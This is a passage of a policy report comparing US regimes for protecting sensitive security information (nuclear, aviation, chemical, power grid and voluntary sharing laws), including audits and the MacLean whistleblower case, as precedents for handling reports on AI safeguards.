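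During the exercise, the attackers try to reach a "target set" and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the plant. Electronic equipment simulates gunfire and explosives. If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant adds temporary protection while it works on a permanent fix.

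The NRC completed 33 exercises in 2025. It cancelled two others because of bad weather and one because of the shutdown.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their approved strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers disabled part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out their strategy effectively | 2 |
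| Indeterminate | Something unusual distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

The NRC does not publicly name the plants behind the poor results, although it gives more detail in a nonpublic part of the report. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year, and rated every resulting finding Green, meaning "very low" significance. A plant can therefore fail a realistic test of its defences and still receive this rating. There may be a good explanation, such as a small mistake that the guards corrected the same day, but the NRC doesn't give one in the public report.

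Even so, the public learns more from these counts than from the colours, and an attacker learns almost nothing that would help. The same is true of the results of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge. Such numbers are useful only if the attackers in the test were good. Outsiders could try Anthropic's challenge and judge its difficulty, but a nuclear plant's attack scenarios are secret.

### Readers in Congress and the audit offices

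Congress has required the NRC to report on these exercises every year in unclassified form and, if needed, in classified form. In June 2026 the NRC sent the 2025 results to the Senate's environment committee. The restricted enclosure describes each finding, so members and their staff can ask why an ineffective exercise received a Green, though the public may never hear the answer.

Auditors can read protected material and publish conclusions about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did this in a 2003 report that Thomas later cited in the first Diablo Canyon ruling. GAO auditors reviewed the NRC's inspection reports, its records of past exercises, and how it had classified the problems it found.

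GAO concluded that inspectors often played down security problems by treating them as "non-cited violations". A plant didn't have to respond to these in writing, and inspectors didn't have to check that it had fixed them. At one plant, several people set off metal detectors, but guards let them in without a physical search, and they could then walk around the protected area without an escort. GAO also found that the NRC had no routine way to collect findings from different plants and spot common problems.

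The auditors also criticized the mock attacks. Plants used more guards in the exercises than on a normal day, and the attackers carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics. The NRC objected that the audit dealt mostly with the period before September 11 and misrepresented its treatment of minor violations. By 2025, the NRC's exercises had special forces advisers and electronic weapons.

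GAO's account of the unsearched visitors shows how much an auditor can publish safely. It explained what had gone wrong and why the NRC's classification was too lenient, without naming the plant or including anything that would have helped someone break in. Readers couldn't have learned this from a cover letter or a count of Green findings.

The NRC also has its own inspector general, who reports to Congress on the audits and investigations he or she conducts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes the agency's current reforms as "a critical undertaking".

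### The dispute over less inspection

Those reforms will change what the published figures mean. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led mock attacks (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). After the 2026–2028 cycle, each plant will run its own exercise and the NRC will observe. Each inspection will include one exercise instead of two. The NRC is also cutting its security inspection procedures from 11 to four.

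The Union of Concerned Scientists sees this as part of a wider retreat. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, pointed out in June that the NRC had recently eliminated the security office it set up after September 11. He argued that the proposed security rule would no longer require guards to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Owners could also replace their armed guards with local police, who might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. His group did welcome stricter protection of some reactor fuels against theft.

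In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC cited 25 years of experience in response to concerns about the inspection changes. It argued that inspectors could meet the same basic goals with about half the resources by judging a plant's security as a whole instead of working through a list of separate requirements. Chairman Nieh similarly defended the proposed rule as a way for the NRC to concentrate on "credible risks".

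Lyman could make his case about the rule because its text is public. Outsiders have a much harder time testing the NRC's claim about inspections, since the evidence is in reports they can't read. Testing it will become harder still when plant owners run the mock attacks, because an owner has an interest in an easy exercise. NRC observers could insist on a difficult one, but the public would see only the result.

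## How does aviation's Sensitive Security Information differ, and what has gone wrong with it?

Screeners, airline staff, airport managers and contractors all need parts of an airport's security procedures to do their jobs, so the airport can't limit those procedures to a small team of guards. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens air passengers, therefore uses looser rules than the NRC. It can share Sensitive Security Information (SSI) with people who have no security clearance and, in many cases, no background check.

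The Federal Aviation Administration created the Sensitive Security Information label under a 1974 law that followed a series of hijackings and bombs on airliners, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014). Congress gave TSA the power to use the label two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### What counts as SSI

The power is now in section 114(r) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. As CustomsMobile's copy of the statute shows, TSA's Administrator must prohibit disclosure of information from security work if he or she decides that disclosure would do any one of three things:

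- invade someone's privacy without justification
- reveal a trade secret or confidential commercial or financial information
- be detrimental to the security of transportation

The section applies "notwithstanding" FOIA, so agencies can withhold SSI under Exemption 3.

Only the third test concerns attackers, and it is easier to meet than the NRC's test under section 147 because any detriment to transportation security is enough. The second test protects business secrets even if they are useless to terrorists, so a scanner manufacturer's confidential prices could carry the same marking as information about the scanner's blind spots.

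TSA's regulations are in part 1520 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Transportation Department issued a twin, part 15, at the same time in May 2004. The Department of Transportation's *Protection of Sensitive Security Information*, in its 2018 edition, lists 16 categories, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Plans and warnings | Security programmes and contingency plans; security directives; circulars about threats; other threat information; lists of critical assets |
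| Defences | Specifications for detection and communications equipment; security measures; screening information; computer security; training materials |
| Weaknesses | Vulnerability assessments; details of inspections and investigations |
| People, business and research | Identities of certain security staff; confidential business information; research and development |
| Everything else | Other information that TSA or the Transportation Department determines is SSI |

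Some of these categories are very broad. The screening category includes every image on a screening monitor and the test scores of every screener. The last category lets officials protect information that fits none of the other 15.

The inspection category is more precise, and it has a time limit, which the nuclear rules lack. When TSA finds a violation at an airport, it withholds the airport's name, a description of the violation and the regulation involved for 12 months after the event. It then releases them, but never reveals the gate or other exact location. In the meantime, it may publish an airline's total number of violations but not an airport's.

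The date alone determines whether the information can be released, so nobody has to make the assessment that the NRC's rule on corrected defects requires. The disadvantage is that the period runs from the date of the violation, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem, so information about a continuing weakness could be released. Withholding the exact location reduces that risk, and other categories may still protect the details of the weakness.

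### Access by role

SSI circulates among "covered persons", a group that includes airports, airlines, shipping companies, ports, airline reservation systems and researchers whose security work the government funds or approves. A trade association can become a covered person by signing a confidentiality agreement. The rules also bind current and former employees and contractors, as well as job applicants.

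A covered person may normally share SSI only with another covered person who has a need to know. People can have that need because they carry out approved security work, are training for it or supervise those who do it. Lawyers and technical advisers qualify if they need the information to advise a covered person on security requirements, and federal employees qualify if they need it for their official duties.

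A nuclear plant must obtain an FBI check on most readers, while the Department of Transportation "may" make access depend on a background check. Officials can also restrict a particular document to named people or groups, so the most sensitive documents can circulate less widely than the rest.

Access by role is quick for people with a recognised job. A trainee screener can read the screening procedures without waiting months for a decision. But an independent engineer has no role that entitles her to read about the scanners, even if she knows more about them than anyone at the airport. A rule copied from this one would exclude independent researchers who test AI safeguards in the same way.

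The handling rules are also lighter than the nuclear ones. Sensitive Security Information can be stored in a locked desk. Covered persons must mark every page with the words "Sensitive Security Information" at the top and a warning at the bottom. Unlike the first page of an SGI document, these markings don't show who designated the information or when, so a doubtful label is harder to trace.

But SSI is protected even when it isn't marked. Anyone who receives unmarked SSI must mark it and tell the sender to do the same. A covered person who learns that SSI has reached unauthorised people must promptly report the leak to TSA or the responsible department. Violators face civil penalties, and officials can order them to retrieve what they disclosed. Federal employees can also lose their jobs. Unlike a wilful violation of the nuclear rules, an unauthorised disclosure of SSI carries no criminal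 penalty, according to the House Oversight Committee.

### Who can apply the label and who can remove it

Many people apply the label, since anyone who writes a document in one of the listed categories has to mark it. TSA's SSI Office, which the agency set up in February 2005 and staffs with career employees, gives guidance and reviews documents before release. The Administrator has the final say, and can add information that isn't on the list or decide in writing that something on it no longer qualifies. The Administrator can also allow a limited disclosure after finding in writing that it would do no harm.

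A reader who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it with the person who applied it or with the SSI Office, then with that office's director, and finally with the head of TSA. John Roth, then the DHS inspector general, had used this process himself and told Congress that it was "structured to ratify" TSA's own decisions (Roth, 2017, *Transparency at TSA*).

### The 2005 audit and section 525

In 2004 two House members, David Obey and Martin Sabo, objected that TSA had labelled its answers to their questions as SSI, although it had not treated the same information as sensitive a month before. They asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to investigate.

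GAO reported in June 2005 that TSA had no guidance on what counted as SSI or who could designate it. TSA didn't track its SSI documents or regularly review whether they still needed protection. One of TSA's boards had written that identifying SSI often seemed "ad-hoc, marked by confusion and disagreement". GAO also found no specialised training to help employees apply the label consistently.

Congress responded in October 2006 with section 525 of the homeland security appropriations act for 2007. The section required DHS to promptly review requests to release SSI and to give extensive examples of all 16 SSI categories, according to GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007).

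The act also requires DHS to release certain SSI on request once it is three years old, unless the department determines that it must remain SSI or another law exempts it. According to the House Oversight Committee, the Secretary must make this determination in writing. The requirement excludes material that is still part of a current security plan or directive, and someone has to know that a document exists to ask for it. Still, the department must explain why older material should stay secret, which the nuclear rules never require.

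Section 525 also gave parties to civil cases in federal district courts a way to read SSI. An injured passenger suing an airline for ignoring its own security programme, for example, must show that she has a substantial need for the relevant parts and can't obtain equivalent information elsewhere without undue hardship. She or her lawyer must pass a background check, and TSA or the judge must determine that the information isn't so sensitive that her access would risk harming the nation. She can then read those parts for her case, but she can't publish them. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace had no comparable statute to rely on when the NRC refused it a closed hearing.

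Few litigants used the new procedure at first. By the time of GAO's report in November 2007, parties had sought SSI in nine civil cases. One party had asked TSA for a final decision, and TSA released part of the material but withheld the rest as too sensitive or irrelevant. The SSI Office received 490 requests to review records between February 2006 and January 2007. Government bodies made 62 percent of them, the public made 30 percent under FOIA, and litigants made 8 percent.

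GAO concluded that DHS had met every requirement in section 525 and had acted on all the recommendations from 2005. This was progress, but GAO focused on whether TSA had adequate policies and procedures, while later investigators examined whether senior officials followed them.

### The 2014 House investigation

The House investigation began with a dispute over a presentation on airport security breaches. DHS gave it to Representative Jason Chaffetz before a July 2011 hearing on perimeter security, and he made parts of it public. A DHS lawyer accused him of unlawfully releasing SSI. The committee's chairman, Darrell Issa, replied that the SSI rules don't apply to Congress. Andrew Colsky, a former director of the SSI Office, reviewed the presentation and thought DHS might have labelled it improperly because, in his view, it contained public information and cumulative figures that an enemy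 couldn't use.

Colsky told the committee that senior officials had put "extreme pressure" on staff to label embarrassing documents about body scanners as SSI. He acknowledged that part of this was second-hand. The report, which both parties' leaders on the committee issued, found that TSA had improperly designated information to avoid releasing it, although its summary uses the more cautious phrase "possible misuse".

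The emails about a video of Chaffetz are stronger evidence. News organisations had requested footage of him going through an airport checkpoint in 2009. The SSI Office reviewed it and found no SSI, but the head of TSA's security operations objected. TSA's chief counsel proposed a meeting to discuss the objection and asked how quickly staff could "mask the pat-down". TSA then released the video with that part blurred. The blurring might have protected a screening technique, but other passengers at a checkpoint can watch a pat-down.

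The committee also found that TSA had released information its own specialists wanted to protect. Press officers told reporters about air marshals on particular flights. In May 2008 the public affairs office posted body scanner images online after the SSI Office had designated them SSI. DHS later withheld 2,000 scanner images from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that requested them under FOIA in 2009.

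There can be good reasons for such releases. Kip Hawley, then TSA's Administrator, defended one disclosure about air marshals by citing "real and timely security benefits". The scanner images helped the public understand what screeners could see when many people were worried about privacy. Some of the 2,000 withheld images might also have revealed more than the published samples did.

But officials often gave the SSI Office no written explanation, or gave one only afterwards. Robert Metzler, the office's former deputy director, told the committee that his staff couldn't tell whether to keep protecting similar images in training documents or court cases. Colsky had complained in 2008 that he couldn't sign court papers confirming that information was SSI, because he might see the same information on the news that day.

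TSA also moved the SSI Office several times within the agency. The office once reported to the Administrator's chief of staff but ended up under the Federal Air Marshal Service. Colsky said this had made it a "throwaway office". TSA answered that the move put the office alongside the officials who managed classified information.

TSA had made changes by the time the committee published its findings. In 2012 it combined its scattered policies in a handbook, which included a standard form for revoking the label. It also trained all employees, including press officers, and set up an online system for reporting leaks. The committee called these improvements significant but pointed out that political appointees could still easily bypass the process. It recommended that the Administrator explain in writing any decision to override the SSI Office before releasing the information.

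### The inspector general's redactions

The next dispute began in July 2014, when Inspector General Roth sent DHS a draft audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. TSA marked several passages as SSI. Roth had read these passages and wanted to publish them. His objections appear alongside the redacted audit in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls for DHS Information Systems at John F. Kennedy* (2015).

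Roth's auditors had already published the same or similar wording in reports on the airports in Dallas and Atlanta, and the department had not objected. TSA's reviewers also marked the draft inconsistently. They protected a passage about delayed software fixes on TSA and customs computers, but not the equivalent passage about the immigration agency's computers. Roth also argued that the weaknesses were common to almost all computer systems and that the audit described them too generally to help anyone exploit them.

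Roth challenged the markings in November 2014, wrote again in December and received no reply from the Administrator. In January the SSI Office confirmed its own original decision. Roth could reject weaker secrecy labels such as "For Official Use Only", but he couldn't publish SSI without TSA's agreement. He sent the full audit to the relevant committees of Congress and released the redacted version to the public.

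A similar argument followed over a summary of airport audits. According to MeriTalk, TSA redacted six pieces of information that earlier reports had made public, and Roth concluded that the agency was "abusing its stewardship" of SSI. One of his examples, quoted by HSToday, was a published finding from Dallas that warning lights in server rooms indicated battery problems.

Repeating a published fact can sometimes help an attacker, for example by bringing scattered weaknesses together. Another redaction that Roth described is much harder to defend. TSA asked him to remove a sentence saying that passengers in an expedited screening programme could keep their shoes and belts on, but relented when he showed that its own website said so.

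Huban Gowadia, TSA's acting Administrator, replied at the same hearing in March 2017 (*Statement of Dr. Huban A. Gowadia*, Gowadia 2017). She told the committee that TSA aimed to redact as little as possible and considered a record's age and whether the information was already public. She said that all staff now had yearly training and that every office had at least two people with advanced training. TSA had updated its handbook in 2015. She encouraged auditors to use the existing procedures for challenging a marking. She didn't propose letting anyone outside TSA decide those challenges, and noted that Congress had given the final decision to the Administrator.

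The DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) then reviewed the programme as a whole, at the request of the House homeland security committee, and examined 80 of the SSI Office's reviews. It found that the office followed its procedures, which counts against the idea that its staff routinely abused the label. But it also found errors in their redaction markings, and several of the guides they used were out of date. The office hadn't consistently recorded challenges to its decisions, so twelve years after section 525, TSA could not show how many there had been or how often the challengers had been right.

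US law forbids using the label to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. In 2009, Congress also limited what agencies may withhold from maritime security plans, though a U.S. Senate report noted that agencies already followed the same standards. Such bans are hard to enforce when the agency with something to hide also makes the final decision inside government.

### The air marshal's text message

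An employee who disagrees with that decision may go to the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, did so in 2003, and the Supreme Court decided whether TSA could fire him for it in *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015).

On July 26, 2003, DHS warned that al Qaeda was planning to hijack passenger flights, possibly before the end of the summer. TSA briefed all its air marshals. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message cancelling every overnight mission from Las Vegas until early August. He thought the cancellations were dangerous, and illegal because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to long-distance ones.

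MacLean first asked a supervisor, who told him TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the DHS inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done. Finally, he told a reporter at MSNBC. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations after the story appeared, and TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

TSA learned that MacLean was the source when he appeared in disguise on television in September 2004 and colleagues recognised his voice. It fired him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI. The House Oversight Committee wrote that TSA had applied the SSI label retroactively, three years after the disclosure. But TSA's regulations already covered air marshal deployments in 2003, and MacLean didn't dispute before the Supreme Court that they prohibited his disclosure.

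He relied on the federal whistleblower law, which protects employees who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The law makes exceptions for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and for information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The outcome depended on whether the SSI rules counted as "law" under the first exception.

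The Court held by seven votes to two that they did not. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section of the statute, including once in the same sentence, but had used only "law" in this exception. The second exception requires action by the President, so it would be odd if an agency could create the first. Roberts also pointed out that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the whistleblower law by issuing a rule against whistleblowing, although Congress had passed that law because it didn't trust agencies to regulate their own whistleblowers.

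The government suggested that "law" might include regulations with legal force, or at least those that Congress had expressly told an agency to make. The Court found that the wording ruled out the first reading, and the government couldn't give an example of Congress using "law" in the second sense.

The government also argued that section 114(r) itself prohibited the disclosure. Roberts replied that the section only requires TSA to write regulations and gives it considerable discretion over what they forbid. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, disagreed. According to Oyez's summary, she believed Congress had intended to prohibit such disclosures when it required TSA to issue rules against them. Her argument has some force, since TSA had to prohibit the disclosure once it decided that the information would be detrimental to security. But the prohibition still depended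 on TSA making that judgement.

The government also warned that the ruling would leave the secrecy of SSI to the personal judgement of each of TSA's 60,000 employees. The Supreme Court called this concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the President to address.

The SSI rules still apply after the ruling. TSA can discipline an air marshal who sells flight schedules, or one who leaks information without reasonable grounds to believe that it reveals danger or wrongdoing. A federal employee who has such grounds may still hesitate to disclose it. Roth testified that the vague categories make it hard to know what is SSI, and that TSA had punished whistleblowers by labelling information as SSI years after they disclosed it. Gowadia said that she would not tolerate retaliation and encouraged employees to take their concerns to the inspector general, as MacLean had done before he called the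 reporter.

Congress could specifically prohibit such disclosures in a statute instead of leaving the prohibition to an agency's rules. Employees would then lose this protection even for leaks like MacLean's, unless the statute made an exception. The whistleblower law in his case also covers only federal employees, so an airline pilot who sent the same message to a reporter could not have relied on it. Most people who know how AI safeguards fail work for private companies, so a whistleblower exception for AI would have to cover them explicitly.

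## What do the chemical plant and power grid rules add?

The United States protects security information about chemical plants much as it protects Sensitive Security Information in aviation. Its power grid rules are more unusual because they let people outside the industry apply to read protected documents. Two other laws cover security information that companies hand over voluntarily.

### Chemical plants

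In 2007 DHS began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that regulated sites with chemicals a terrorist could steal or release. Companies reported the chemicals they held, and those with high-risk sites had to assess those sites' weaknesses and write a security plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, later ran the programme.

Most of the resulting documents are Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). As with most SGI, a document qualifies because of its type. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) lists nine types, including vulnerability assessments, site security plans, the department's letters about those plans, and inspection documents. The last is any other chemical security information that the Secretary of Homeland Security considers similar.

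As with SSI, readers need a work-related reason, such as carrying out approved security measures or advising a company on the law. DHS can also require a nondisclosure agreement and a background check. Its handling procedures add a short training course, which the regulation doesn't mention, that makes someone an authorised user. CISA's cover sheet for protected documents, *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, gives a person who accepts a document immediate access to that document only.

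DHS may decide that someone outside the listed roles has a need to know, so an independent chemist could get access at its discretion. The regulation contains no procedure for her to apply and no appeal if DHS refuses.

CVI must be treated like classified information in legal proceedings, which goes further than the court rules for SSI. Suppose DHS takes a company to court for breaking the chemical rules, and the company asks for a protected document about another site. The government can ask the judge in private to remove passages. It can also offer a summary, or a statement admitting the facts that the passages would tend to prove. The judge reads the original and must accept the substitute if it is enough for the company to prepare its defence. The court then seals the original in case of an appeal.

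In lawsuits unrelated to enforcing the chemical rules, nobody gets access to the protected information unless the Secretary allows it. Section 525 lets an air passenger ask a federal court for SSI, but a family injured in an attack on a chemical plant would have no equivalent right.

The substitute statement is still a useful idea for AI. A developer could admit in court what share of dangerous requests its classifier missed, without showing which ones.

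### What happened when the chemical law lapsed

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. Some members questioned the programme's effectiveness, its cost to companies and its overlap with other rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky called the programme a burden in a floor speech two days before the deadline.

CISA told companies that about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by the rules, according to a notice quoted in Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that CISA cancelled upcoming inspections and moved roughly 100 inspectors to a voluntary programme. CISA also stopped checking workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had been vetting about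 9,000 names a month, and had found more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism while the rules were in force.

The security plans already in government files could still do harm if disclosed after that day. The CVI rule stayed in the regulations, and the eCFR still contained its definition of protected information in August 2026. CISA continued to treat the material as sensitive. In a September 2024 notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2024), it argued that it still had a reason to collect the paperwork for CVI access because some people still needed to know the information.

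It is less clear what CISA could do about a leak. CISA's *Reporting Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Incidents* acknowledges that the agency can't enforce compliance with the chemical security regulations, which include the CVI rule. Someone fined for leaking an old security plan could therefore challenge the fine. Similarly, a FOIA requester could argue that a lapsed law no longer supports Exemption 3. The agency might then have to rely on Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information and has little to do with terrorism. Congress could avoid this problem in a law on AI safeguard reports by making the protection outlast the programme that produced the documents.

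Three years later, Congress had not revived the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) estimated that 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025. CISA's staff for chemical work fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Company representatives told GAO that they had less contact with CISA about weaknesses in their security. Officials and companies considered the loss of watchlist checks the most serious problem, because private companies can't search the list themselves. In May 2026, CISA was still exploring whether it could offer such checks under its other powers.

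### How an outsider can read about the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states. In 2015 Congress added section 215A, which protects Critical Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), to the Federal Power Act. FERC (2016) wrote the detailed rules and merged them with an older scheme for energy infrastructure. The Secretary of Energy can also designate information as CEII, and the Energy Department has its own regulation for doing so.

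The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) applies the CEII label to engineering details, design details and vulnerabilities that could help someone plan an attack. The label can also cover other information about the high-voltage network if officials designate it. The older part of the definition excludes information that gives only a facility's general location.

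A power company that wants this protection must explain why the information qualifies and how long the protection should last. It must also separate the sensitive passages where feasible and supply a redacted version for the public as far as practicable, neither of which the nuclear rules require.

FERC keeps the full document secret while the company's claim is pending, and the rule sets no deadline for deciding the claim. An exaggerated claim could therefore go unexamined until someone asks for the document.

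For example, a university engineer who studies how blackouts spread might need a model of the regional network. To request it, she sends FERC's CEII Coordinator a signed request with a statement of need, which explains how her work depends on the information, why she can't do the work without it, whether anything else would serve, and how long she needs it. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Coordinator gives the company at least five business days to comment, then weighs her need against the sensitivity of the information.

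If FERC approves, she can use the model only for her stated purpose and discuss it only with other authorised people. She must store it securely, report any leak, and return or destroy it if FERC asks. FERC may audit her compliance. Once FERC has verified her, she needn't prove her identity or sign an agreement again for the rest of the calendar year, but she must still justify each request.

Someone asking FERC for protected information about the power grid needs no job in the industry and no FBI fingerprint check. FERC tries to answer within FOIA's deadlines, while a residents' group seeking nuclear Safeguards Information could wait more than seven months. This is the closest precedent so far for giving independent AI researchers access to protected parts of a safeguard report. However, because of the nondisclosure agreement, a requester may learn that the grid is badly protected and be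 unable to publish the evidence.

Other people can get information more quickly. A landowner near a proposed project can get detailed maps of its path without signing anything. A participant in a FERC case can ask the company directly for the full document. Unless someone objects, the company must provide it within five business days after the participant sends a signed protective agreement.

CEII designations last up to five years. FERC can renew them, or remove them early if the information could no longer help anyone damage the energy system. Even after a designation lapses, FERC keeps the document secret until the Coordinator decides to release it, and the engineer must keep protecting her copy. The expiry date still gives FERC an occasion to review the document, though nothing forces it to.

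If FERC denies her request, she can appeal to its General Counsel within 20 business days. The General Counsel normally has another 20 to decide whether the information is CEII and, if it is, whether she should still have it. After that she can go to a federal district court. A company can use the same route to challenge a decision to remove the label. The General Counsel works for FERC, much as the official who makes the final decision on an SSI marking works for TSA, but the CEII rule itself provides for a court to review the label.

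### Naming utilities that broke cybersecurity rules

The hardest test of this system concerned the names of utilities penalised for breaking cybersecurity standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that FERC oversees, writes and enforces these standards for the grid. When it penalised a utility, it used to publish a redacted account of the violation without the utility's name.

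In 2018 Michael Mabee, a campaigner for grid security, used FOIA to ask which company had accepted a $2.7 million penalty after data about its systems appeared online. FERC identified it as Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Mabee and others then asked for many more names, and FERC considered the requests case by case. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, again without naming the company it had penalized.

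Staff at FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in a joint white paper in August 2019. Each penalty notice would have a public cover letter giving the utility's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty. Everything else would be secret, so the public would have learned which utilities broke the rules but would no longer have seen the redacted accounts of what they did.

Supporters of naming argued that customers pay for a utility's security and deserve to know when it fails, and that publicity would give managers a reason to improve. Utilities and their trade groups replied that a list of offenders would show attackers where to look for weaknesses, especially if it also identified the standard each company had broken. They also feared that companies would become less willing to report their own violations, which NERC relies on them to do.

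In a second white paper in September 2020, the staff sided with the utilities. They announced that NERC would ask FERC to treat each cybersecurity penalty notice as CEII in its entirety and would stop publishing even the redacted versions. This left people who had asked for more information with less than they had in 2018.

The security argument for hiding a company's name is strong while a fault remains open, and it may still have some force if the company breaks the same rule repeatedly. But it is a weak reason to hide the name forever. One alternative is a time limit, such as TSA's 12-month limit on hiding the names of airports. The NRC already names nuclear plants in its letters about security findings. A regulator of AI safeguards could name a developer after the developer had fixed a weakness, and describe the weakness in general terms.

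### Information that companies volunteer

So far, the government has mostly been able to demand the documents it protects. It also offers companies legal protection in exchange for information that no law requires them to provide.

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets a company send DHS information about weaknesses in, say, a dam or a telephone network and ask in writing for it to be treated as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). If DHS accepts the request, it can't release the information under FOIA, and state and local governments can't release it under their own disclosure laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, no one else can use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses PCII without permission can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

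Regulators can also use a PCII submission to protect infrastructure, but they can't use it for unrelated regulatory purposes unless both the company and the DHS official who runs the scheme consent. The law does not protect the underlying facts. If a company tells DHS that its control room has no lock, an inspector can still visit, find the unlocked door and penalise the company. A company also can't get this protection for material it submits to support a licence application.

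A chemical plant that shows CISA a new vulnerability assessment now does so voluntarily, so PCII is the natural protection for the assessment. If information is both CVI and PCII, the chemical rule requires anyone holding it to follow the PCII restrictions too. PCII would suit AI safeguard reports less well if a law required developers to send them to DHS, because the reports would no longer be voluntary.

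The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique, along with measures for defending against attacks. They can share these with the government and with each other, sometimes automatically and in real time, but must first remove personal information.

In return, the information companies share is exempt from FOIA and state disclosure laws, an exemption that can also matter for AI records. Companies are also protected from lawsuits over the sharing and, when they share with each other, from antitrust law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Sharing doesn't waive a legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice.

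*Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, by the law firm Hunton, lists limits on regulatory use among the Act's protections. Agencies generally can't use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities or bring an enforcement case against it, though they may use the information when writing cybersecurity rules. As with PCII, a regulator can still find the same problem through its own investigation.

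Neither law would suit a complete safeguard report, because a regulator needs the report to judge whether the safeguards are good enough and to act if they are not. The 2015 Act might suit a narrower purpose, such as warning rival developers about a new jailbreak. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act doesn't specifically mention AI, but Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such warnings, thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI requires. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said Congress should still add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model.

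The Act may not last long enough for that. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. One, signed in February 2026, applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information during the gap could not have known this would happen. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension runs to December 11, 2026.

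In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal. Only the House version of the annual defence bill included one, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Paul, now chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in how companies share information, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new companies from starting to share.

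### The six regimes compared

The table covers the main rules and leaves out most exceptions. "Appeal" means the options for someone who wants access or disputes the label.

| Regime | Trigger | Access test | Expiry | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGI (nuclear) | Detailed security measures whose release could significantly raise the risk of theft or sabotage | Need to know, FBI check and a finding of trustworthiness | None for most information | Presiding officer in a hearing; court under FOIA | Civil fines; prison for wilful violations |
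| SSI (transport) | One of 16 categories | Recognised role and need to know | None for most; some can be requested after three years | SSI Office, then the head of TSA | Civil fines |
| CVI (chemicals) | One of nine kinds of document | Need to know and training; background check optional | None | None in the CVI rule | Civil fines, doubtful since the 2023 lapse |
| CEII (power grid) | Details useful to an attacker, or other designated grid information | Statement of need and nondisclosure agreement | Five years, renewable; secret until FERC releases it | FERC's General Counsel, then federal court | Dismissal or possible prosecution for FERC staff |
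| PCII (volunteered) | Company submits information and asks for protection | Need to know and training | None | Court under FOIA | Dismissal, fine or up to a year in prison for federal employees |
| 2015 Act (cyber threats) | Company shares signs of an attack or defensive measures | Participation in sharing; no individual vetting | None for shared information; the Act itself is due to lapse on December 11, 2026 | Court under FOIA | Loss of legal protection for companies that ignore the Act's terms |

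## What happens when the evidence is classified?

An engineer can read FERC's protected documents about the power grid once she has explained her need and signed an agreement. To read classified information, she would need a security clearance. The government has now decided to classify some of its own testing of AI models, so most people who study the models can't see useful evidence from those tests.

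### How classification works

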